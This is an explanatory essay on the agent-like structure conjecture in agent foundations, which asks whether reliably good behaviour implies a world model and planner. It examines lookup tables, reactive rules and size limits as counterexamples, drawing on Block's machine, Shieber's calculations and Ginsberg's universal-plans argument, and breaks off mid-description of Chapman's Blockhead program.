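# Counterexamples to the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

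## What does the conjecture say, and what would refute it?

The agent-like structure conjecture is a claim in agent foundations, the branch of AI theory that tries to define agents mathematically. According to the conjecture, a system that reliably brings about some outcome in many different circumstances must contain information about how the world responds to its actions, a representation of the outcome, and a procedure that uses both to choose what to do. Nobody has yet stated this precisely enough to prove it, which is why people also call it the agent structure problem. Dovetail, a research group that works on the question, classes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" on its page *Agent structure problem*.

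The conjecture matters partly because engineers can measure a machine-learning system's performance much more easily than they can examine its internal structure. If the conjecture is mostly true, good performance puts a lower limit on how much agent-like structure a system has. If it is false, some systems perform well across a wide range of environments without such structure, and Dovetail expects those systems to be less dangerous.

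### A robot in a maze

A robot stands somewhere in a maze of 400 squares and has to reach the exit. At each step it senses which sides of its own square have walls, then moves one square north, south, east or west. The maze, together with the robot's position in it, is the environment. Each sensor reading is an observation, and the list of all readings so far is the observation history. The history matters because many squares look alike. If the robot senses two parallel walls, it can infer that it is in a corridor, but it needs earlier readings to work out which one.

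A policy is any rule that turns the observation history into the next action, whatever goes on inside it. One way to build a policy for this robot is to give it a map that records, for each of the 400 squares and each of the four moves, the square where the robot ends up. Those 1,600 entries form a world model, which is stored information sufficient to predict what follows from each action in each state. The robot can also use the map to locate itself, by ruling out every square that does not fit the observation history. A mark on the exit square represents the goal. While the robot is operating, a procedure called a planner generates candidate routes, traces each one on the map and picks one that ends at the mark. Agent-like structure consists of a world model, a goal and a planner. Alfred Harwood's *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025) gives much the same list as the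 normal meaning of the term.

A second robot chooses its moves from a list. To make the list, its builder ran the first robot from every starting square and recorded the move it made after each observation history. The second robot just looks up its current history and makes the recorded move. Both robots take the same route from any given starting square, so they have the same behaviour despite their different structures.

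*Behavior versus structure*, another Dovetail page, defines a system's behaviour as its actions as a function of its observations. A mathematical function is only a set of input–output pairs and doesn't specify how to get from the input to the output. So *x* + *x* and 2*x* are the same function calculated in different ways, and quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that compute it. Length and running time are properties of the algorithms, and apply to a function only indirectly, for example through the shortest program that computes it.

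This literature also uses "behaviour" to mean what the system does to the world, for example the robot's effect on where it ends up rather than its table of moves. The two uses are broadly compatible, because policies that give the same action after every history will drive the same environment through the same states (or, where chance plays a part, through the same states with the same probabilities). Neither use covers what happens between observation and action.

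How a system produces its behaviour matters because tests cover only some inputs, and two programs that agree on all the tested inputs can differ on the next. If someone moves the exit of the maze and moves the mark on the first robot's map to match, that robot plans a route to the new exit, while the robot with the list walks to the old one until somebody rewrites the list. A commenter on Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) objected, roughly, that if two systems behave alike, it doesn't matter how they do it. Harwood granted this for programs that agree on every conceivable input.

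### Three statements of the claim

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked in August 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, according to *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place. Garrabrant did not claim to know what either term should mean. Garrabrant saw the real task as finding definitions that make the implication true, useful and faithful to the original idea, and mostly doubted that any exist. Defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim true but useless. Garrabrant tentatively described the architecture as a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. This description left "world model" and "search" undefined, and Garrabrant also allowed the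 architecture to be in the system's causal history instead of in the system itself.

The question reappeared in *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth's programme for finding out what kinds of agent natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition tend to produce. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) states it more fully, starting from wording that Thomas Kwa wrote for a $5,000 bounty. The premise is that a system steers things far away from it into a small fraction of their state space (the set of all conditions they could be in). In the maze, the robot could start on any of 400 squares and finishes on one. "Far away" means that many causal steps lie between the action and its target. The conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows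 larger or optimises harder.

Wentworth then added the word "robustly" to the premise, after Thane Ruthenis pointed out the gap in a comment on his post. Ruthenis's example of what the word has to cover is a thermostat that holds a room at its set temperature while a hostile civilisation tries to cool the room down. An ordinary thermostat also steers the temperature, against draughts and cold nights, but it needs no world model because it never has to respond in a new way.

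Wentworth requires an agent-like structure to have separable parts, including a search process and a world model. The search process takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. It need not list and evaluate every action, which Wentworth calls brute-force search and regards as only one way of searching. It counts as a separate part because it interacts with the rest of the system only through the goal it receives and the plan it returns. The world model must be separable in the same way, taking in observations and answering queries from the search process. Wentworth calls the form of those queries "a wide-open question". The post also doesn't specify a mathematical framework for the system and its surroundings, or exactly define the probability in the conjecture's conclusion.

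Alex Altair and a team from AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, came closer to a mathematical statement in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). They split the world into a policy and an environment, each with an internal state. Write *s* for the state of the environment and *m* for the memory of the policy. One step of the loop then runs:

- the environment emits an observation, *o* = observe(*s*);
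- the policy updates its memory, *m*′ = update(*m*, *o*);
- the policy outputs an action, *a* = act(*m*′);
- the environment moves to a new state, *s*′ = next(*s*, *a*).

The conjecture also needs a class of policies and an environment class, the set of environments in which the policies have to perform. Altair and colleagues run every policy in every environment for *t* steps and give each policy a single score across all of them. For the robot, the environment class might be all mazes of a certain size, and the score might be the share of mazes in which it reaches the exit within 1,000 steps. The question is what structure the policies that score at least some threshold *p* have in common.

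This formulation does not assume the answer, because the score depends only on the states that the environment passes through. Containing a planner does not in itself change a policy's score. Altair and colleagues note that even when the score is an expected utility, many policies could score well without resembling a utility maximiser internally. Their working hypothesis is that the surviving policies have three parts: a world model that starts with no information about which environment it is in and updates on observations, a planning module, and a representation of values.

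They acknowledge that most of the objects in the set-up have only a type signature, a statement of what goes in and what comes out. The score is defined only as "a real number for each policy". The degree of agent structure has no definition yet, although the limit statement they hope to prove would bound it from below. They therefore decline to call the result a conjecture.

### The naive version

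Strip the qualifications from all three statements and what remains is a sentence definite enough to test:

> Every policy that performs well contains a world model and a planner.

Garrabrant asked a question, Wentworth wrote "very likely" and "robustly", and Altair and colleagues set out to find the conditions under which the implication holds, so none of them asserts the naive version. But people do assume it when they infer a planner from an impressive performance, and some short summaries come close to it. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, describes the conjecture as the claim that a system with agent-like behaviour "must have agent-like structure", then adds that in its own setting performance alone implies nothing about structure. The naive version is still useful, because each policy that violates it points to a qualification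 that a true theorem would need.

The conjecture is that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, not the converse. It does not imply that a system with a world model and a planner will perform well, and such systems often don't. Alex Flint observed in the comments on Wentworth's post that a very general modelling-and-planning program, connected to real sensors and motors, can do nothing of interest because it is too slow.

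The naive version covers every policy, so a single exception refutes it. The exception has to show real competence and have no planner. It may well contain a world model, because the claim requires both a planner and a world model.

Competence is harder to establish than it looks. In the same discussion, Flint suggested several possible counterexamples, as brainstorming rather than as refutations. A nuclear bomb reliably changes the state of distant objects. A pathogen steers a large population towards coughing. A computer with an automated exploit for an unknown security flaw waits a day and then takes over machines across the internet. None of the three plans anything. Adam Jermyn replied that the bomb does the same thing wherever it goes off and succeeds by brute force, so perhaps a theorem should require actions that depend on the starting situation. The exploit works until someone patches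 the flaw, and the pathogen spreads until immune systems or vaccines stop it. Eigil Rischel added that the bomb fails even the original premise, because a high-entropy state is by definition a large part of the state space rather than a small one.

These replies seem right, and they imply that a counterexample has to respond to its circumstances and keep succeeding as they vary across the environment class. A robot that always walks ten squares east is not a counterexample, even though it will escape from some mazes.

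Failing to find a planner inside a program does not show that there is none. Flint describes a program that starts with some plan, samples a batch of possible world models, and scores each for how well it meets the modelling objective. It adjusts the plan a little for each model, giving more weight to those that score better, and then samples again. It never stores its overall picture of the world, yet Flint argues that it converges on the plan that an agent with separate modelling and planning parts would have reached, though it uses more computation. This counts against Wentworth's demand for separable parts. It does not refute the naive version's claim about planners, because the program still predicts the results of plans and improves them while it runs. Flint thought it would be more interesting to prove that the most efficient version of such a program has to separate modelling from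 planning.

### A higher bar for disproof

Refuting the naive version of the conjecture is not enough to refute the conjecture itself. Flint asked Wentworth whether one system that steers the far-away world without a world model or planning would refute it. Wentworth answered that it could in principle, but that we would more likely learn from such a system that the problem description had left something out. A disproof should argue that "there isn't anything basically like the claim which is true".

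The reasoning is that anyone who works on the problem has to choose a framework and make the vague words precise. A proof is useful if it holds in any one framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to cover all such frameworks. Wentworth's model for such a disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved for one formal system and which extends in an obvious way to any other system that can express enough arithmetic.

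Wentworth expects many attempts to fall short because they treat agents and environments as arbitrary programs, which real ones are not. An argument from Rice's theorem has this flaw, since the theorem implies only that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Similar reasoning would show that learning is impossible, because a learner that has to be ready for any function needs exponentially many examples. The world has helpful regularities, such as a finite speed for signals and laws that stay the same from place to place, and a disproof must still hold in environments that have them. Toy cases are not enough either, because Wentworth wants a framework that allows for both hidden state and exponentially many states. A maze of 400 squares has hidden state but too few states.

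A proof of the conjecture must show more than that a system's behaviour is equivalent to an agent's. The coherence theorems of decision theory, for example, show that any strategy which no other strategy beats outright is equivalent to maximising expected utility. They describe the system's choices but leave open whether anything inside it represents a utility or computes an expectation.

The higher bar carries a risk, because a defender could answer every counterexample by adding another condition, until the claim covers only systems that someone built as planners. The claim would then amount to Garrabrant's worthless definition. Altair and colleagues ask whether the conditions capture something that occurs naturally, which is a reasonable check. A limit on size probably passes, since every physical system has one, but a condition that someone would think of only to exclude an awkward case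 fails. Altair and colleagues add that a disproof would be "equally exciting".

### Four kinds of counterexample

A lookup table that lists an action for every possible observation history can match any planner's actions exactly without predicting anything.

A reactive rule maps the current observation to an action, using little or no memory. For example, a robot can reach the end of any maze without loops by following the left-hand wall.

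A distilled policy, typically a neural network trained on a planner's choices, immediately outputs the move the planner would have found by searching.

A specialist performs well because its environment class is narrow. One example is a robot that is only placed in straight corridors with the exit at the east end.

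## How can a lookup table copy any agent, and how large must it be?

Take a deterministic agent, meaning one that always gives the same action after the same observation history. Write *O* for the set of observations it can receive, |*O*| for the number of them, and *T* for the horizon, the number of steps over which anyone will judge its performance. This recipe turns it into a lookup table:

1. List every sequence of observations of length 1, then every sequence of length 2, and so on up to length *T*.
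2. For each sequence, reset the agent, feed it the observations one at a time, and write down the last action it gives.
3. Throw the agent away.
4. To run the table, add each new observation to the record of earlier ones, find the row for that sequence and output the action written there.

The recipe doesn't depend on how the agent works, so Altair and colleagues can say that any well-performing policy could have a table version. The rows don't need to include the agent's own earlier actions, because the observations already determine them. McDermott (2013) uses the same shortcut for a table of stored conversations in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. If the agent uses random numbers, the builder can draw them in advance and record what the agent does with them. In the Turing Test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. A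 single judge would never notice that the random numbers had been fixed in advance, but two judges who typed the same things and compared notes would find that they had received identical answers.

Suppose a tester tries to tell the table from the agent by choosing each observation based on the actions so far. The tester has seen no actions at the start, so the table and the agent receive the same first observation and return the same first action. The tester then has the same evidence in both cases, so it picks the same second observation and gets the same second action, and so on up to step *T*. The argument also applies when an environment supplies the observations, so the table and the agent get the same score.

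McDermott points out that a judge could easily spot a lookup table that produced every reply at the same speed, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. To fix this, McDermott proposes storing a time with every character of every reply.

The table has no row for step *T* + 1, so the builder has to add a default, such as stopping or repeating the last action, while the original agent would have carried on as before. This matters for a system that has to keep something going indefinitely, but not for a robot that has already left the maze. The builder also has to know *T* in advance, because a tester who can choose the length of the test after seeing the table can always run past its last row.

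### Counting the rows

There are |*O*| sequences of length 1, |*O*|² of length 2, and so on, so for two or more possible observations

> rows = |*O*| + |*O*|² + … + |*O*|ᵀ = |*O*|(|*O*|ᵀ − 1) / (|*O*| − 1).

With 10 possible observations and 20 steps, the table has about 1.1 × 10²⁰ rows. If there are four possible actions, each row needs 2 bits, and the whole table takes about 28 exabytes (28 billion gigabytes), even if the rows are in a fixed order so that the observation sequences don't have to be stored. With only two possible observations but 100 steps, the table has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows.

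Each further step multiplies the table's size by roughly |*O*|, so with binary observations, doubling the table lets it cover only one more step.

### One row per state

Tables are not always enormous, because many environments don't require a separate row for every history. Suppose that each observation reveals the whole state of the environment, and that what happens next depends only on that state and the action. How the robot reached its present square then has no bearing on what it should do next, so some optimal policy looks only at the current state. (With a deadline, the best move can also depend on the number of steps left. The table then needs a row for each combination of state and steps remaining, which is still far from exponential.)

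For a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves, a table with one row per cell has 100 rows of 2 bits each, or 200 bits in all. The robot can follow it from any cell to the exit by a shortest route. The number of rows doesn't depend on the horizon, so the same table works however long the robot runs.

The lookup table is also smaller than a planner for the same grid. A world model that gives the result of each of the four moves in each cell has 400 entries of 7 bits, or 2,800 bits. A more compact map of a 10-by-10 grid could record only which of the 180 boundaries between neighbouring cells have walls. That takes 180 bits, plus 7 for the position of the exit, which leaves 13 bits for the planner before the total exceeds the table's 200 bits. No ordinary programming language can express a route-finder in 13 bits. The usual objection that lookup tables are absurdly large therefore does not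 apply in this environment.

The table is small only when there are few states. If the exit can be in any cell and the robot can see where it is, the state becomes a pair of positions, and the table grows to 10,000 rows. If there are instead 50 doors, each open or shut and all visible to the robot, the original 100 rows become about 10¹⁷. This is one reason Wentworth insists on environments with exponentially many states.

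### Why hidden state brings the exponential back

Now suppose the robot walks past 100 lamps, each red or green, and then comes to 100 identical forks. At the nth fork, it must turn left if the nth lamp was red and right if it was green. A table indexed by the current observation has only one row for "fork", so the robot would turn the same way every time. A table indexed by the full history can produce the right turns, but for the first fork alone it needs a row for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible histories.

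A robot could do this task with only 100 bits of memory for the lamps and a counter for the forks. The table is so large because it needs a separate entry for every history, even when the differences between histories are irrelevant. At the first fork only the first lamp matters, yet the table repeats the same answer for every combination of the other 99. McDermott gives a similar example in which the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A program that stores the name in one slot can use the same continuation for everybody, whereas a lookup table needs a separate copy of the continuation for each name.

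Hidden state doesn't necessarily make the table enormous, because the table only needs rows for histories that can occur. The second maze robot of the previous section faced one fixed maze with 400 possible starting squares and no randomness. At most 400 histories of any length can occur, so 1,000 steps need no more than 400,000 rows. But if the robot's sensor occasionally misreads any of the four walls, all 16 readings are possible at every step, and 20 steps need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ rows. Varying the maze has a similar effect, since a 20-by-20 grid has 760 internal boundaries and so about 6 × 10²²⁸ possible patterns of walls.

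### Block's machine

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy remarked that a machine that looked up its responses in a complete stored dictionary would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense. Ned Block gave the standard philosophical version of the argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block considers every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has a finite number of typable words. A large team of programmers keeps the conversations in which the second party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores them. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it finds the conversations that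 begin A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. In a second version, the programmers store a tree with a single reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The agent-like structure conjecture is a different claim, but both involve inferring something about the inside of a system from its behaviour, and the same objection applies to each.

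Block estimates the machine's size starting from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Supposing, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, Block gets 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree is much smaller because only the judge's sentences branch. If the judge types half of the 100, it has around 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is still far too many to build. Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a claim about what intelligence *is* fails if there could be one exception, even in a universe with different physics.

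One objection is that the machine works only up to a fixed length of test. Block replies that the same is true of people, since nobody could pass a Turing Test that lasted 500 years. Block admits that people probably do have an unlimited capacity that the machine lacks, if one ignores death, distraction and limits on memory. But specifying what to ignore requires talking about mechanisms inside the person, which a behaviourist isn't entitled to do. People working on the agent structure problem can talk about those mechanisms, so this defence of the machine doesn't carry over to their problem. A person or a planner may also fail eventually, but not because a builder fixed the number of rows in advance.

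### Could such a table exist?

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceptually possible and then calculates how long a conversation it could handle. Storing information more finely than about one bit per cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres would take enough energy to create a black hole. At that density, the accessible universe could hold fewer than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that covers every conversation of *n* bits needs about 2ⁿ entries, so it would not fit in the universe once *n* reaches roughly 670. English carries about one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

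The maximum test length grows only with the logarithm of the storage, so it depends little on the estimate of the universe's capacity. If that estimate were too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude, the table could still cover a conversation of only about 800 words. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refines the figures. A store the size of the universe could cover about 37 seconds of conversation, and a universe ten times older would add 0.6 seconds. Signals from most of that store would arrive too late to be used, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile, at a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds.

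These limits apply to a table that covers all conversations, but a judge only ever holds a few, and a cheat could store just those. Shieber therefore uses random sampling to draw conclusions about the conversations that didn't take place. If a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, the chance that it succeeds in over 75% of *k* conversations drawn at random is less than e^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The draw has to be random because a judge who sticks to topics the programmers prepared for learns very little, as does anyone who tests a policy only in environments its builder foresaw.

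Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), uses addition to make the point about partial tables. A person who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and looks up each list's total in Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, each chapter has ten billion sections for the second number, and so on for twenty levels. It needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the universe, and Levesque concludes that it "cannot exist". A shortened edition with 10²⁰ entries could perhaps exist, but the chance that it covers a random list is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

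Book B does the same job and is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a 10-by-10 table of sums of single digits and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has actually learned to add, even if that person has never heard of addition. Book B still uses a lookup table, but only for the 100 smallest cases, and relies on the regularities of arithmetic for the rest. Levesque leaves the matter open, since a more deviously designed book might produce the sums without adding. Similarly, a size limit that rules out the giant table for an agent doesn't show that whatever remains is a planner.

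### Does anything of the agent survive in the table?

McDermott, who worked on artificial intelligence at Yale, accepts that the table is unimaginably large but objects to the comparison with a toaster. He estimates that, even with tight restrictions on vocabulary, the judge can type about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ different things at each turn. Fifty turns give more than 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ combinations (the paper prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which looks like a slip).

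Block imagined people writing the table, but McDermott proves that a mechanical procedure could produce it from a program. Suppose some program can play Aunt Bertha for an hour. It reads a sentence, works out a reply from a store of facts, updates the store and repeats. The procedure replaces the instruction to read a sentence with a separate branch for every sentence the judge could type. Within each branch the sentence is known, so the procedure can calculate the reply in advance and leave only an instruction to print it. It repeats this for each later turn inside every branch until the hour is used up. The result is a huge list of "if" statements, which amounts to a lookup table.

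Compilers routinely make changes like these to speed programs up, and none of the changes alters what the program does. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent. If the original had beliefs, the table may have them too, so we can't assume that it is mindless.

This may be a good reply to Block, but it doesn't rescue the naive version of the conjecture. Whether a table has beliefs is hard to settle, whereas anyone can check whether it contains a planner. Each rewriting step moves some calculation from the time when the program runs to the time when somebody builds it. After the last step, nothing generates candidate actions or compares their predicted results at run time. McDermott adds that there is "no longer any need for the knowledge base", because every effect of the stored facts is already written into the replies. The planner can disappear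 gradually and still be gone at the end. (Whether the planning that went into *building* the table should count is a separate dispute.)

### Possible in principle and able to exist

McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Block's machine would matter only if Turing had been defining thinking. A definition has to hold in every possible world, while a practical test only has to work in this one. McDermott doesn't see what difference this makes. The distinction matters a lot for the agent-like structure conjecture, because different versions of the conjecture cover different sets of systems.

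A lookup table only has to be possible in principle to refute the naive version of the claim. That version still fails when restricted to policies that could physically exist, because the 200-bit table for the grid has no planner and could fit in almost any device.

The formulation by Altair and colleagues is mathematical, so physical limits do not automatically exclude giant tables, which count if the chosen class of policies includes them. Altair and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the policies, or enlarging the environment class until it produces histories for which a given table has no row. Enlarging the class works against a table that lists only the histories from its original tests. It fails against the full table, which already has a row for every sequence up to *T*, unless the new environments add new observations or a longer horizon.

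Garrabrant's question allows the agent-like architecture to lie in the system's causal history, so a table recorded from an agent is not a counterexample. A counterexample would need a table with no agent in its history. A giant table could arise that way by pure chance, but only as a logical possibility, which was all Block's argument required.

Wentworth's version is about what real systems are very likely to contain, so a counterexample must be able to exist and must be something that training or selection could plausibly produce. Block's machine meets neither condition. The grid table can exist, but it is one of the toy cases that Wentworth sets aside. Tables still pose a difficulty for the claim in his version that agent-like structure becomes almost certain as systems grow. If the horizon stays fixed, a growing system eventually becomes large enough to hold the full table. The full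 table stays too large to fit only if the horizon grows faster than the logarithm of the system's size.

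## What kind of size limit would exclude lookup tables?

Altair and colleagues, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, suggest excluding giant tables by admitting only policies below a certain description length, which is the number of bits it takes to write a policy down in a fixed language. They call a table "in some sense the longest description of a given behavior". If a shorter description of the same behaviour fits within the limit, it is itself a policy, with whatever structure the compression has. They also warn against setting the limit too low to admit a real agent, since a ten-line program can do only a limited amount. The method therefore fails in the 100-cell grid of the previous section, where the 200-bit table is shorter than any ordinary planner, so any limit that admits the planner also admits the table. In larger environments, whether the limit excludes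 tables depends on exactly what it measures.

### A short program that prints the table

Suppose a planner is a 10-kilobyte program, about 80,000 bits, that receives binary observations and chooses among four actions. Its table for 100 steps has the 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows counted in the previous section and takes about 5 × 10³⁰ bits to write out. But a program barely longer than the planner can specify the same table. It needs only a few extra lines, for a loop that runs the planner on every observation sequence of up to 100 steps and prints its last action for each. This program would take far too long to finish, but description length doesn't include running time.

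The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure, a planner's lookup table is never much more complex than the planner. If a limit on the shortest description of the behaviour allows the planner, it therefore also allows every table, network or rule that acts in the same way. To exclude the table, the limit has to apply to the policy as written, with all its rows.

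A limit on length alone doesn't prevent a policy from working by lookup. Suppose the printing program stored the rows in memory instead of printing them, then looked up each observation history as it arrived. It would now be a policy, and its text would still be short. It would run the planner on every possible history before the first observation and only do lookups afterwards. This policy is a poor counterexample to the conjecture because its text contains a planner, but excluding it would still take a limit on memory or set-up time.

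The choice of language matters less. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language adds at most that length to the program. A few thousand extra bits are negligible for a table of 5 × 10³⁰ bits, although they would far exceed the 200 bits of the grid table.

### Histories that can share a row

A builder can also shorten a table without putting a planner in it. For example, a robot might pass one red or green lamp at each step and have to raise a flag whenever the number of red lamps so far is odd. Its full table has one row for each history. But all histories with an even number of red lamps require the same responses to any later lamps, so the builder can merge them, and can merge the odd histories for the same reason. The policy then needs only four rows, one for each combination of even or odd count and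 next lamp, and these work for any number of steps.

The merged table is a finite-state machine, with a fixed set of memory states and a rule that gives the next state and the action for each state and observation. Computational mechanics, which studies how much memory a process needs, covers the general case in which actions may be partly random. It puts two histories in the same class, or "causal state", if every sequence of future inputs gives both the same probabilities of future outputs. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) proves that this is the unique smallest grouping that keeps all the predictive information. *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (2026) describes the causal states as giving the smallest exact agent with classical (non-quantum) memory. An agent that can tolerate some errors can be smaller still, because it can also merge histories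 whose futures are only similar.

So counting histories overestimates the size of table that a behaviour requires. That size depends on the number of states in the smallest machine with that behaviour.

Sometimes merging barely helps. The robot in the previous section walks past 100 lamps and then has to make the matching turn at each of 100 forks. When it reaches the first fork, it must still distinguish all 2¹⁰⁰ lamp sequences, because each requires a different series of turns. Its 100 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a machine written as a list needs at least one row per state. A full table for the task has about 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ rows, so merging reduces it by a factor of about 100 at most.

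*Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* (2021) gives a way to express the memory requirement in bits. If *P*(*s*) is the probability of being in causal state *s*, the average requirement is

> *C* = −Σ *P*(*s*) log₂ *P*(*s*).

With random lamps, this comes to about 1 bit for the robot with the flag and 100 bits for the other robot just before the first fork.

Merging also implies that a memory limit can never exclude the merged table while allowing a planner with the same behaviour. Any policy must be in different memory states after two histories that call for different actions later. A planner therefore needs at least as many memory states as the merged table, and one that stores a map and half-finished routes will usually have more.

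### What each limit lets through

Here is how the unmerged table for 100 binary observations fares under four different limits.

| Limit on | The full table | What else passes |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, as written | Fails, at about 5 × 10³⁰ bits | A short program that fills in the table at start-up; a search that takes centuries over each move |
| Working memory | Passes, since it needs only about 100 bits to keep its place | Any policy whose bulk lies in fixed rules |
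| Running time per action | Passes, with one step for each new observation | Any fast policy, however large; slow planners fail |
| Circuit size, as written | Fails, with at least about one gate per row | Compact reactive rules and trained networks; slow planners fail |

A lookup table needs little working memory because its rows are a fixed part of the program, and the policy only has to remember which row it has reached. A limit on the combined size of the program and its working memory removes this advantage. A limit on running time favours lookup tables over planners, because planners need time to compute, while a table whose rows form a tree only has to select the next branch after each observation.

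Circuit size measures both storage and computation, because every stored bit that affects the action and every operation needs a place in the circuit. A long calculation therefore needs a large circuit. Altair and colleagues hope for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a machine-learning model must have, based on its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it performed. The number of parameters most closely resembles circuit size, since a plain feed-forward network uses each of its weights once per action.

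Adding computation time to description length has nearly the same effect. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) discusses one such measure, called KT complexity. The KT complexity of a table is the smallest possible sum of a description's length in bits and the time a fixed machine needs to work out a single entry from that description. The machine can jump to any part of the description. If the 80,000-bit planner takes a million steps to choose an action, the sum is about 1.1 million, because the machine can run the planner on just the one history in question. If the planner took 2¹⁰⁰ steps per action, the sum would be more than 10³⁰, which is not much better than writing out the rows.

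KT is the minimum sum of length and time over all descriptions of a behaviour, so it still depends only on the behaviour and can't distinguish the million-step planner from its table. Calculating that sum for the policy as written does distinguish them, and a limit on it also excludes the program that fills in a table at start-up.

A theorem by Eric Allender and colleagues, which *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* restates, connects KT with circuit size. For a table with 2ᵐ one-bit entries, write κ for its KT complexity and *s* for the size of the smallest circuit that computes any entry from its position. Then, apart from finitely many small cases, there is a constant *C* such that

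> *s* ≤ *C*κ²(κ² + *m*) and κ ≤ *Cs*²(log *s* + log *m*).

If either quantity grows faster than every polynomial in *m*, so does the other. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) gives a similar bound in both directions. It follows that a problem has polynomial-size circuits exactly when the KT complexity of its answer tables grows polynomially, as *A note on dimensions of polynomial size circuits* states. A proof about which policies grow faster than every polynomial can therefore use whichever measure is more convenient.

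### The universal-plans debate

Planning researchers argued over much of this in the late 1980s. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed giving a robot a plan that specifies a reaction to every situation it might meet, so that it never has to stop and replan. A planner constructs this "universal plan" in advance from a goal and a description of the available actions. In one example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them down.

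Matthew Ginsberg thought this an "(almost) universally bad idea". Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from situations to actions and asked how large a circuit it would need. Suppose that the robot has *n* binary sensors, that every combination of readings can occur, and that the only decision is whether or not to act. There are 2ⁿ situations and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. Now count the circuits with *g* gates. Each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types, and each input comes from one of *g* + *n* signals, as does the final output. That allows at most 16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺¹ circuits. If there is to be at least one circuit for every plan, then, taking logarithms,

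> 4*g* + (2*g* + 1) log₂(*g* + *n*) ≥ 2ⁿ.

For large *n*, log₂ *g* is close to *n*, and *g* has to be at least about 2ⁿ/(2*n*). This counts the same circuit again each time its gates are renumbered, and correcting for that raises the minimum to about 2ⁿ/*n*. (Ginsberg states it more loosely, as "on the order of" 2ⁿ.) With 50 sensors, 2ⁿ/*n* is about 2 × 10¹³ gates. The great majority of plans need nearly this many, because halving the number of gates reduces the number of possible circuits to roughly its square root.

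For a typical function, then, a lookup table is not very wasteful. It has 2ⁿ one-bit rows, which is only about *n* times the number of gates in the smallest possible circuit.

But the argument also applies to planners, as Ginsberg noticed, because a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He replies in *Universal Planning* that people seem to solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", that a program might do the same, and that this depends on the environment behaving predictably.

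Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's count covers arbitrary functions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because it would take a circuit of size exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, and if structure can make a planner small, it can also make other kinds of policy small.

Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! (362,880) ways. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day and ran it on a version with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. Its central system, a circuit of 152 gates, controls a handful of visual markers, which are pointers to places in the scene. The circuit can send a marker to a block with a given letter, move it a set distance, make it jump to the next object in some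 direction, or bring it to where another marker is.

Blockhead copies the rightmost stack. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table and back up one block, then jumps it to the right until there is nothing further. The marker is then at the bottom of the stack to be copied. Blockhead reads the letter there and finds another block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of the matching block to the table, one at a time, and adds the matching block to the copy. It then moves the marker up one block in the original and does the same for the next letter, until the marker reaches empty space.

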